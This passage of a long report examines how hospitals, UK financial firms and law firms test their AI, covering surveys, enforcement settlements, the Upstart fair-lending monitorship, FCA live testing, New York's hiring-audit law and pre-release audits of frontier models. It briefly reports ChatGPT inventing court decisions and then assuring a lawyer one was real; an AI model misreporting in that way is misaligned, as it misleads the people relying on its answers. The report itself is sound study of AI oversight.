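Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 answers but also counted hospitals whose models were not connected to their records. In this wider group, 66 per cent had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, 53 per cent had evaluated them for bias, and 53 per cent monitored them after launch. Hospitals tended to do all three or none. About 47 per cent did all three for most of their models, 33 per cent did none, and about a fifth fell in between.

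### Which hospitals test least

Independent hospitals test much less than those that belong to a larger system, and the gap is growing. The table appears to count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Customer of the leading record vendor | 69% | 80% | 64% |
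| Customer of another record vendor | 53% | 52% | 45% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 47% |

The increase in accuracy testing came from hospitals that belong to a system and from customers of Epic, the leading vendor. These are often the same hospitals, so the table cannot show which factor matters more. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive models (37 per cent, against 86 per cent of system members), so fewer of their patients are exposed to untested models.

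The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons that Nong's team suggested for skipping tests, including cost, a lack of technical staff, the absence of any financial reward and a belief that nobody requires testing. A very small hospital also has too few patients to test precisely, however much it spends. Suppose it treats 30 patients with sepsis in a year and its alert catches 80 per cent of cases on average. By chance alone, the hospital could easily measure a rate anywhere from about 65 to 95 per cent. If only five of the 30 patients belong to a minority group, it can learn almost nothing about bias. Such a hospital needs evidence from the vendor or from hospitals with similar patients.

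Hospitals in a health system can pool their patients to test a model, but the pooled result may not hold at each hospital. In re-tests of the first Epic sepsis model, the same software performed quite differently at hospitals in one network. The survey question was about evaluation on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could truthfully answer yes if its system had tested the model only at a distant city hospital.

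In the 2023 data, hospitals that built predictive models were more likely to test locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers put this down to expertise, since building a model and testing one take similar skills. In 2024, 80 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had some from the company that supplied their record system, 52 per cent had some from other companies and 50 per cent had built some themselves.

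Another, simpler explanation may be that a hospital has to test a model on its own patients while building it, and can count that as a local evaluation. Its survey answers don't show whether it tests the models it buys as carefully. Local testing is most useful as a check on a vendor's model, yet hospitals that rely on such models seem to test less often.

Hospitals also tested more when they used models to predict inpatient risks than when they used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Prioritising inpatient models is sensible if staff time is short, but Nong's team warned that hospitals may wrongly assume administrative tools are low-risk. For instance, a clinic might double-book patients whom a model flags as likely to miss their appointments, and those who do turn up then wait longer.

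### Several bodies accountable for evaluation

In 2024, hospitals also said who was accountable for evaluating their models. About three quarters named more than one person or group, and 38 per cent named four or five. The most common answers were a committee for predictive AI (66 per cent), department heads (60 per cent), a committee on clinical decision support (56 per cent) and a senior executive (55 per cent). Only 3 per cent chose none of the listed options.

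Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines of defence in banking, where the staff who use a model, the risk managers and the internal auditors each have a separate job. The comparison is generous, because the hospitals only ticked boxes on a list, and their answers do not show whether a committee reviews the department's work or each assumes the other has done it. A hospital with four accountable bodies may therefore have four checks or a small-scale problem of many hands.

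"Accountable" also had a narrower meaning here than in Bovens's definition. The question was about who is responsible for evaluating models, and every option was inside the hospital or its parent system, so the answers do not show whether a patient or regulator could call the hospital to account.

### What UK financial firms report

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105 firms, 94 per cent had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously. About half reviewed them periodically, and a similar share did leakage testing, which usually means checking whether a system reveals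 confidential data.

In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 88 per cent of firms using AI reported using accuracy or similar measures to monitor models. The questions in the two surveys differed, and a firm can calculate a model's accuracy occasionally without monitoring it continuously, so the gap between the results does not show that monitoring collapsed in two years. The regulators also warn that changes in the survey's scope and respondents limit comparisons between years.

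*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that about 77 per cent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only 24 per cent claimed it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A firm that does this may have no test of its own to show a regulator, only the vendor's assurance that it tested the product. Thirty-four per cent of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI.

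This matters more than it did two years ago, because third parties now supply 53 per cent of the systems that firms consider most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. More than half of respondents (54 per cent) said they had difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models. The PRA expects banks to apply those principles to all their models, so some firms are admitting that they struggle to do what their supervisor asks. Their answer is more believable than most because a firm gains nothing by inventing a weakness. Figures that count systems rather than firms need more caution, because ten firms reported 43 per cent of all the systems.

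In the 2024 survey of 118 firms, 84 per cent of those using AI had at least one person accountable for their overall approach to it. When the regulators asked who was accountable for particular uses of AI and their outputs, 72 per cent of firms named executives, 64 per cent named developers and data scientists, and 57 per cent named the staff who used the system. Most firms named at least three people or groups.

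This question came closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than the hospitals' question did, because it covered what the systems produce as well as who evaluates them. But a firm that names its executives, developers and users as accountable has not settled who must answer when a model wrongly refuses a loan. For larger UK banks, the senior managers regime partly solves this by making one person responsible for model risk, whom regulators can penalise.

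### Lawyers' answers about testing

Surveys of lawyers often come from bar associations, consultants and legal publishers, and some of the publishers sell AI tools themselves. Many of the questions are about whether lawyers use AI and whether their firm has a policy on it, so the answers reveal little about testing. Financial regulators have collected a little data on in-house lawyers. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, are the systems most likely to invent a citation. In the 2024 UK survey, they made up 29 per cent of the AI in firms' legal departments, the highest share of any business area.

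Even if a survey asked law firms directly whether they had tested an AI research assistant before buying it, their answers would be hard to interpret. A firm could truthfully say yes if its partners had tried the tool on 20 old questions or if its librarians had graded 500 answers against a standard they set in advance, but only the second test would give the firm a useful error rate to share with a client.

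### How much a yes is worth

The hospitals' answers have the same weakness. The questionnaire gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy measures, and equal false-alarm rates across racial groups as an example of a bias measure, but it set no minimum for the number of patients or the time covered. A hospital that checked a model once in 2021 therefore counts the same as one that checks every month. The questionnaire also didn't cover whether hospitals tested models before using them, so some of these evaluations probably took place after deployment.

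Respondents were describing their own organisation's diligence, and MedTech Dive notes that excitement about AI and concern about bias may have led hospitals in the 2023 study to overstate how much they evaluate. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may well have helped to choose the software. Although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, 15 per cent of hospitals with models answered "don't know" about accuracy testing in 2024, and 21 per cent did so about bias testing. If that person doesn't know whether a test took place, its results probably weren't shared widely.

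Roughly half of hospitals did not reply. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of hospital, such as small or rural ones, but they could not adjust for the possibility that careless hospitals were less likely to reply. If only 50 per cent of the non-respondents with predictive models had tested most of those models for accuracy, compared with 71 per cent of the respondents, the true national figure would be about 61 per cent.

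The evaluation questions also covered only predictive models, although 31.5 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in their records in 2024. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models, 28 per cent were using generative AI. It seems unlikely that many of them tested this newer, less predictable technology more carefully.

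Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect it to respond with tougher supervision and enforcement. The failings may not concern testing, and the firms may not be the ones that answered the survey. But failings at so many firms are a reason not to take a self-reported 94 per cent rate of written policies as a sign that AI is under control.

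For accountability, the most useful figure would be how often a bad test result stopped a system from being used. The hospitals were not asked this, so a hospital would count as having evaluated its sepsis alert even if it found that the alert missed two thirds of cases and switched it on anyway. A better question would be how many tools the hospital had rejected, delayed or turned off in the past year because of a local test. A hospital that had tested 30 tools and rejected none would need to explain why, though it might just have chosen good tools.

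There are signs that in-house checks hold AI systems back in finance. According to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), firms at meetings with UK regulators in late 2025 said that cautious risk teams and traditional validation methods were slowing deployment. The firms may have wanted lighter rules, which would give them a reason to exaggerate the delay. A slow review is also not necessarily strict, since a validation team can take six months and still approve a bad model.

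## Enforcement cases and a court-free monitorship

When a bank or hospital says in a survey that it tests its AI, usually nobody checks the answer. But in a few cases, a public authority or an outside monitor has examined an organisation's testing in detail. The three companies below that faced government action all settled without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations against them were true.

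### An advertised hallucination rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' conditions and treatment plans. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and four major Texas hospitals gave it their patients' data. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over these claims. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) describes it as the first settlement to deal with the accuracy of a company's advertised AI metrics.

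A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's in-house test picked summaries at random and used a second AI system to compare them with the patients' medical records. When that system flagged a possible severe hallucination, a physician reviewed the summary and corrected it.

If the physicians read only flagged summaries, the measured rate depended on how many errors the second system caught. If it had caught half of them, the true rate would have been twice the measured one. To establish such a low rate, Pieces would also have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination, according to the rule of three. The company itself decided which hallucinations counted as severe.

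According to the spokesperson, the attorney general's staff interviewed the company and received extensive documents on its classification system, evidence and calculations. The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate". It gave no corrected rate, so outsiders can't tell how inaccurate the attorney general thought they were.

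Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It told HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the agreement, and pointed out that the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. The lack of a standard is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it also means that a hospital could not have known what the advertised rate measured.

Pieces paid no civil penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, as the National Law Review notes. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known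 limitations and potentially harmful uses.

Pieces can therefore keep setting its own pass mark, but hospitals will be able to see how it tests. A hospital that knows the method could ask its own doctors to read a few hundred summaries that the second system did not flag. The auditor option may be less useful, because Pieces would presumably choose and pay the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did with theirs.

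### Tests that a student lender allegedly never ran

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances private student loans. The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, lists allegations going back to 2014. Earnest's models scored each applicant, and the scores affected both approval and the interest rate. Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. According to the attorney general, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points.

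The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, such as people of one race. Earnest's staff chose the refinancing model's variables without firm rules for deciding whether a variable predicted default. The company designed a later model at least partly to replicate the first one's decisions, so any bias in the first could have carried over.

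Earnest's compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy. According to the attorney general, the officer never received any. Earnest could still have truthfully answered yes to a survey asking whether it had such a policy.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but denied the allegations, saying it was settling to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. The payment was not for the missing tests alone, because the attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for their rejection.

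Earnest must now test its underwriting models for discrimination every year, and plan further tests after events such as a model update. It must record the data, settings, dates of use and test results for each model, and the inputs and prediction for each applicant. The attorney general can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts consumers, so her staff could find out which model refused a particular person and rerun the test on it. Outsiders can almost never do this with a lender's model. However, Earnest runs the required tests itself, and the settlement sets no limit on the difference in approval rates between groups. Applicants probably won't see the results, since the attorney general must keep Earnest's confidential information secret.

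The attorney general treated the use of the models without reasonable safeguards, including tests, as an unfair practice in itself. If a company can be penalized for not testing as well as for bad results, it has less reason to avoid a test it expects to go badly. But the risk of a penalty now depends heavily on where a lender does business. The National Law Review reports that the federal government has stopped using disparate-impact analysis in fair-lending cases, which leaves disparate-impact cases to states such as Massachusetts.

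### How the monitor tested Upstart's model

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center compared loan quotes from the online lender Upstart. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, then wrote to the company about possible discrimination, as did five US senators. In December 2020 Upstart and the two groups agreed that Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, would act as an independent monitor. No court or regulator ordered the monitorship. The firm and its statisticians got access to Upstart's model and data, and published four reports by March 2024.

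The monitor's test follows the three steps of a disparate-impact case in US law, the first of which is to look for a gap between groups. If a lender approves 50 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.84. The monitor investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), found that Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in all three quarters examined in 2021 and 2022. The ratios for women and Hispanic applicants stayed above 0.90, and differences in interest rates were too small to count under the monitor's rules.

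A gap like this is common in credit models and is not illegal by itself. In the second step, the lender has to show that the model serves a legitimate business need. Upstart's model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, and the monitor assumed that accurate predictions would meet that need.

The third step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that meets the same need with a smaller gap. The monitor's software retrained Upstart's model with many combinations of its input variables and settings, recording the prediction error and approval ratios each time. The monitor would not recommend an alternative that created a significant new gap for another group or significantly widened an existing one.

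The monitor then had to decide how much extra error was acceptable. It divided past loans into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The error differed from part to part, so the average was uncertain by about 10 points either way. Upstart keeps the details of the error scale confidential. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it deployed its own model, so an alternative was good enough if its average error was within 10 points of the existing model's.

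The monitor looked closely at two candidates, which it called Model 2 and Model 4:

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors funding the loans | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

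The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. Model 2 was essentially as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so even an outsider with full access was testing a system that the company no longer used. The monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

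### The disagreement in the final report

The fourth report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), explains that Upstart refused to accept the 10-point rule and that the two sides were still at an impasse when the monitorship ended. Upstart said its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy.

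To illustrate the technical dispute, suppose the existing model's error on five samples of loans is 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on every sample. The existing model averages 500, give or take about 7, so the alternative's average of 505 falls within the monitor's range. But Upstart would compare the two models sample by sample, find the alternative worse every time, and reject it.

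Upstart's method is better for testing whether one model is really more accurate than another, because it tests both on the same loans. But it can't show whether a 5-point difference matters to the business. The weakness of the monitor's method is that the acceptable range depends on how many samples the tester uses. With 15 samples instead of five, the range would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, although Model 2 would still have narrowly passed.

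The evidence on whether such a difference matters is mixed. The monitor trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small advantages in testing can disappear in use. The test was flawed, however, because the monitor had used later data to choose the alternative's variables. The lenders' estimated loss of profit suggests that the difference does matter.

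Relman Colfax accept that a court might agree with Upstart. They object more broadly that developers tune a model to score as well as possible on one measure, so an alternative will usually score a little worse on it. A lender that rejects every alternative with a lower score will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Some lenders avoid the problem by deciding in advance how much accuracy they would give up, for example 5 per cent on a standard measure, which is a judgement that statistical analysis cannot make for them.

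Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every model update and searches for alternatives when the approval ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed its own technique for reducing gaps but, citing operating costs, planned to use it mainly when the ratio was below 0.80. The company says its approach can lead to substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the approval gap was "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity.

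The monitorship gave outsiders an unusually close look at a working credit model, and the monitor could repeat the company's tests. The public learned the method, but the monitor removed many of the results to protect Upstart's commercial secrets. Because the monitor could only recommend changes, Upstart could decide whether to make the one that would have cost it the most.

### A robot lawyer without a lawyer's test

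DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one time for $36 every two months, to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its chatbot drafted demand letters, contracts and documents for small claims courts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, investigated whether the company had any basis for its claims about the service.

The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the accuracy of the documents and advice most of these features produced, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so. When a customer wanted to sue over an assault, for example, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase about the incident, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Some subscribers complained that their documents were unfit for use. A lawyer could probably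 have found these faults by reading a few dozen letters.

DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that the service performs like a lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as tests. Qualified people must conduct these tests objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts.

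DoNotPay can still use its own staff for the tests, provided they are qualified and objective, but it can no longer freely choose its own pass mark. If it claims that its letters are as good as a lawyer's, it has to compare them with a lawyer's work. The order sets no minimum quality if the company makes no such claim. One member of the public wanted the company to warn customers about possible inaccuracies and explain how its AI works, but the FTC declined to require either.

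The FTC's order against DoNotPay is stronger than the promise that preceded it. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the "robot lawyer" slogan, but the company kept using it. The order lasts 20 years, and violating it can lead to civil penalties.

### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts do not need to know how an AI tool was tested to penalise lawyers for filing invented citations. In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they kept defending the citations after the court questioned them.

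Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had invented. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI, a software vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

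The total tripled in less than ten months, but the tools did not necessarily get worse. More people were using them, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned what to look for. The database also includes people who represented themselves, and not every case ended in a penalty. Nobody counts the filings in which AI was used without a problem, so the total can't be turned into an error rate.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example of hallucination by a specialist legal research system. It also describes a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

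Citations must be almost free of errors, and a firm's own test of the tool is little defence. A tool that invents one citation in 1,000 would be an excellent performer in most pilots, but a firm that files 5,000 of its citations a year without checking them will still file about five false ones. The tool's developer usually faces consequences only if its customers complain or leave.

### When records help, and when they don't exist

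Good records can also clear a company. In November 2019 a software developer complained publicly that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. New York's financial regulator examined the bank's policies and ran its own statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from the state. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. The bank had a programme for checking its model for bias, and could identify the reasons for the decisions customers had complained about. The regulator still criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Goldman's records were more persuasive because the regulator did not have to rely on the bank's own analysis.

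The settlements are weak evidence that testing reduces penalties. Pieces could produce a written method and its calculations and paid no penalty, while Earnest and DoNotPay, which allegedly had few tests to show, both paid. But the authorities applied different laws and made different allegations.

Companies sometimes worry that a bad test result will be used against them. The easiest way to avoid this is to discard the result, but the FTC's order prohibits DoNotPay from doing so. For five years after it last makes a claim about its service, the company must keep any tests, studies or complaints that call the claim into question, as well as the evidence in its favour. Hiding an unfavourable test would itself violate such an order. A company under one could still avoid bad results by not testing, but then it would have no basis for its advertising claims.

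This pressure is weaker on companies that no authority has investigated. The cases above began with bold advertising, public complaints or fake citations that somebody could look up. A hospital that uses a poor sepsis alert, or a bank whose model turns away good applicants, may never attract attention. Successful tests are just as hard to see. If a lender finds that a new model would unfairly reject Black applicants and abandons it, nobody is harmed and there is no case. Enforcement records therefore can't show how often in-house testing prevents harm, even if every allegation in them is true.

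## Outside audits and supervised testing in practice

Authorities investigated most of the companies in those cases only after bold advertising or public complaints. Audits and supervised tests bring outsiders in earlier, before launch or while the system still has few users.

Outsiders can set their own pass mark, so the company can't choose an easy one. They may also see records that the company would never publish, and they can compare organisations. A bank that finds 3 per cent of its chatbot's answers misleading can't tell whether that is poor until someone measures other banks' chatbots in the same way. Outsiders can publish results for customers and courts to use, and some can make a company stop using a system. The European Central Bank could do most of this when it reviewed banks' capital models. The monitor at Upstart saw a great deal but couldn't make the company change its model.

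### AI Live Testing in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a pilot scheme, AI Live Testing, that helps financial firms try out AI systems on real customers. One aim is to speed up adoption, since many AI projects do well in trials but never launch. Towers (2026) calls this "POC paralysis" in *AI Live Testing*, where POC stands for "proof of concept". When the FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025, it offered firms "regulatory comfort" as well as support. A regulator that wants firms to launch may judge them leniently, but firms may also show a helpful regulator faults that they would hide from an inspector.

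The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) describes 67 responses, 52 of them from organisations that the FCA doesn't regulate, such as consultancies, universities and technology suppliers. Respondents welcomed the proposal but wanted the FCA to keep the testing separate from supervision.

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* requires applicants to have already done some in-house testing and to plan to launch within a few months. The FCA is looking for systems that directly affect consumers or markets. It may turn down tools for legal or personnel work, so the scheme will probably not cover the AI research assistants that banks' own lawyers use.

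Suppose a bank wants to launch an AI assistant that helps customers choose investments. In the first phase, discovery, the bank explains what the assistant is for, how it works, who oversees it and how the bank has tested it. The bank and the FCA then discuss the main risks, such as the assistant encouraging someone with large debts to buy shares. They also agree on safeguards and how the bank will deal with any harm.

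In the second phase, framework validation, the FCA examines the bank's plans for testing before and after launch, mainly considering how well they address the risks identified in the first phase. For example, the bank might propose that its advisers read 500 conversations a week and count those in which the assistant overlooked a customer's debts. If only one customer in 50 has large debts, the advisers would see about ten relevant conversations a week, which is too few to measure a failure rate quickly. The bank could fix this by selecting more conversations with these customers.

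In the third phase, system testing, the bank runs the assistant with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The FCA may ask for the monitoring data, and it evaluates the findings together with the bank. Each group of firms tests for about six months.

The outsiders can therefore improve the design of a test, but the firm still carries it out. The FCA says the scheme is not an audit or a technical certification. The regulator can end a firm's participation at any time, and may reconsider it if the firm materially changes how it uses the AI. Losing a place would not in itself ban the product, though the FCA has other powers over firms it authorises.

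The FCA's contractor, Advai, is a London company that specialises in automated testing of AI. The FCA gives Advai everything that participants submit, and Advai's staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements. Because the FCA chose Advai, a bank can't shop around for a more lenient evaluator, as Gujarat's polluting plants could and as manufacturers seeking an EU notified body still can. But Advai (2025) says it expects to help define best practice, and it could benefit commercially if that practice calls for the kind of testing it sells.

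Advai reports that 52 firms applied for the first group. The FCA chose seven, which joined in October 2025: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The second group began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) lists its eight members as Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, which is again taking part through Scottish Widows. Their projects include investment support, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents, and checks for money laundering.

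The FCA first planned to publish its evaluation in late 2026 and now expects to do so in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the public can't tell whether the scheme has found faults that firms' own tests missed, or whether any firm has changed or dropped a system as a result. Good results would be weak evidence of how other firms test, because the participating firms volunteered and had to show that they had thought about governance before the FCA would admit them.

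### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn from AI Live Testing, its supervision of firms and other contact with the industry. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) covers governance, the treatment of consumers (especially vulnerable ones) and operational resilience (a firm's ability to cope with disruption).

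The examples add no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). They cover matters such as testing results across groups of customers and deciding who is responsible for a system. The FCA also holds firms responsible for AI they buy from suppliers. O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) describes the FCA's concern that firms depend too much on those suppliers. In April the FCA reported on its work with about 140 firms, which found it hard to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

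A supervisor can compare a bank's testing with examples from many firms. For instance, a bank that measures only its assistant's average accuracy will find it harder to explain why it didn't check results for vulnerable customers. But lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny, so it advises firms to compare their own uses of AI with the examples and to prepare evidence. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) objects that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

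The FCA is also paying more attention to AI after launch. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, calls for a shift from validation at launch to monitoring in use, because AI models may update continuously. In an October speech, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that major incident reports should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Such reports would help supervisors find faults that a firm's tests missed, provided the firm notices them.

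### Compulsory audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require outside audits of AI that many employers use. It covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants in the city about the tool before using it.

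The auditor calculates ratios like those at Upstart, dividing the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by the rate for the most-selected group. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women can publish the ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

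The auditor can't have helped build or sell the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor beyond the audit fee. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city doesn't routinely repeat the calculations.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for only 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants for 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used AI in hiring and others may have used it in ways the law doesn't cover.

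Employers largely decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the applicant's CV equal weight can decide that it needs no audit, and applicants can't see how recruiters weigh the two. The employer can also make this decision after seeing a bad audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has no duty to publish a report, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

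New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

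Complaints were a poor way to enforce this law because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software gave them a low score, let alone that the employer needed an audit. The small chance of being fined may have mattered more than the low fines, which start at no more than $500.

Banks and medical device makers would be easier to check under a similar law. Examiners can ask a bank for its model inventory, and the FDA publishes a list of authorised AI devices, so an authority would know who had to report. Decision-support software outside FDA review and law firms' research tools would be harder to check, since no authority has a full list of either. A law for those tools would work better if every user had to register, including those that thought they were exempt.

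### Audits of frontier AI companies

Banks, hospitals and law firms increasingly use products built on general language models from a few companies. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed regular outside audits of these companies, covering their safety and security practices as well as individual models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors see, how long they spend and how much they have to trust the company.

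At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with some non-public information. At the fourth, auditors run continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier companies generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels depend partly on methods that nobody has yet fully developed.

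The faults an auditor can find depend partly on the kind of access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, which may expose behaviour that ordinary questions don't trigger. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor see documents, code, data and test records.

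If an AI legal assistant cites repealed statutes, an auditor with black-box access might discover this by asking it the right questions. Test records could show that the company knew about the problem and launched the assistant anyway, which bears more directly on accountability. If those records were incomplete, the auditor might need to interview staff or rerun the tests to find out whether the company knew.

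Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. They also suggest ways to make auditors' income depend less on the client, such as having companies pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports this idea, though it didn't test a central fund on its own. An auditor might also soften its findings to stay on good terms with the few companies that can offer it useful access.

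### The US government's tests before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests some AI models before their developers release them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

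CAISI focuses mainly on national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers often give it versions with fewer safeguards so it can measure what the model can do, which few customers could arrange. CAISI designs its own tests and can compare companies, but it publishes only some of its results, and the agreements gave it no power to block a release. A developer may still delay a model if CAISI finds a problem, though outsiders would seldom learn why.

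### Assurance laboratories for healthcare

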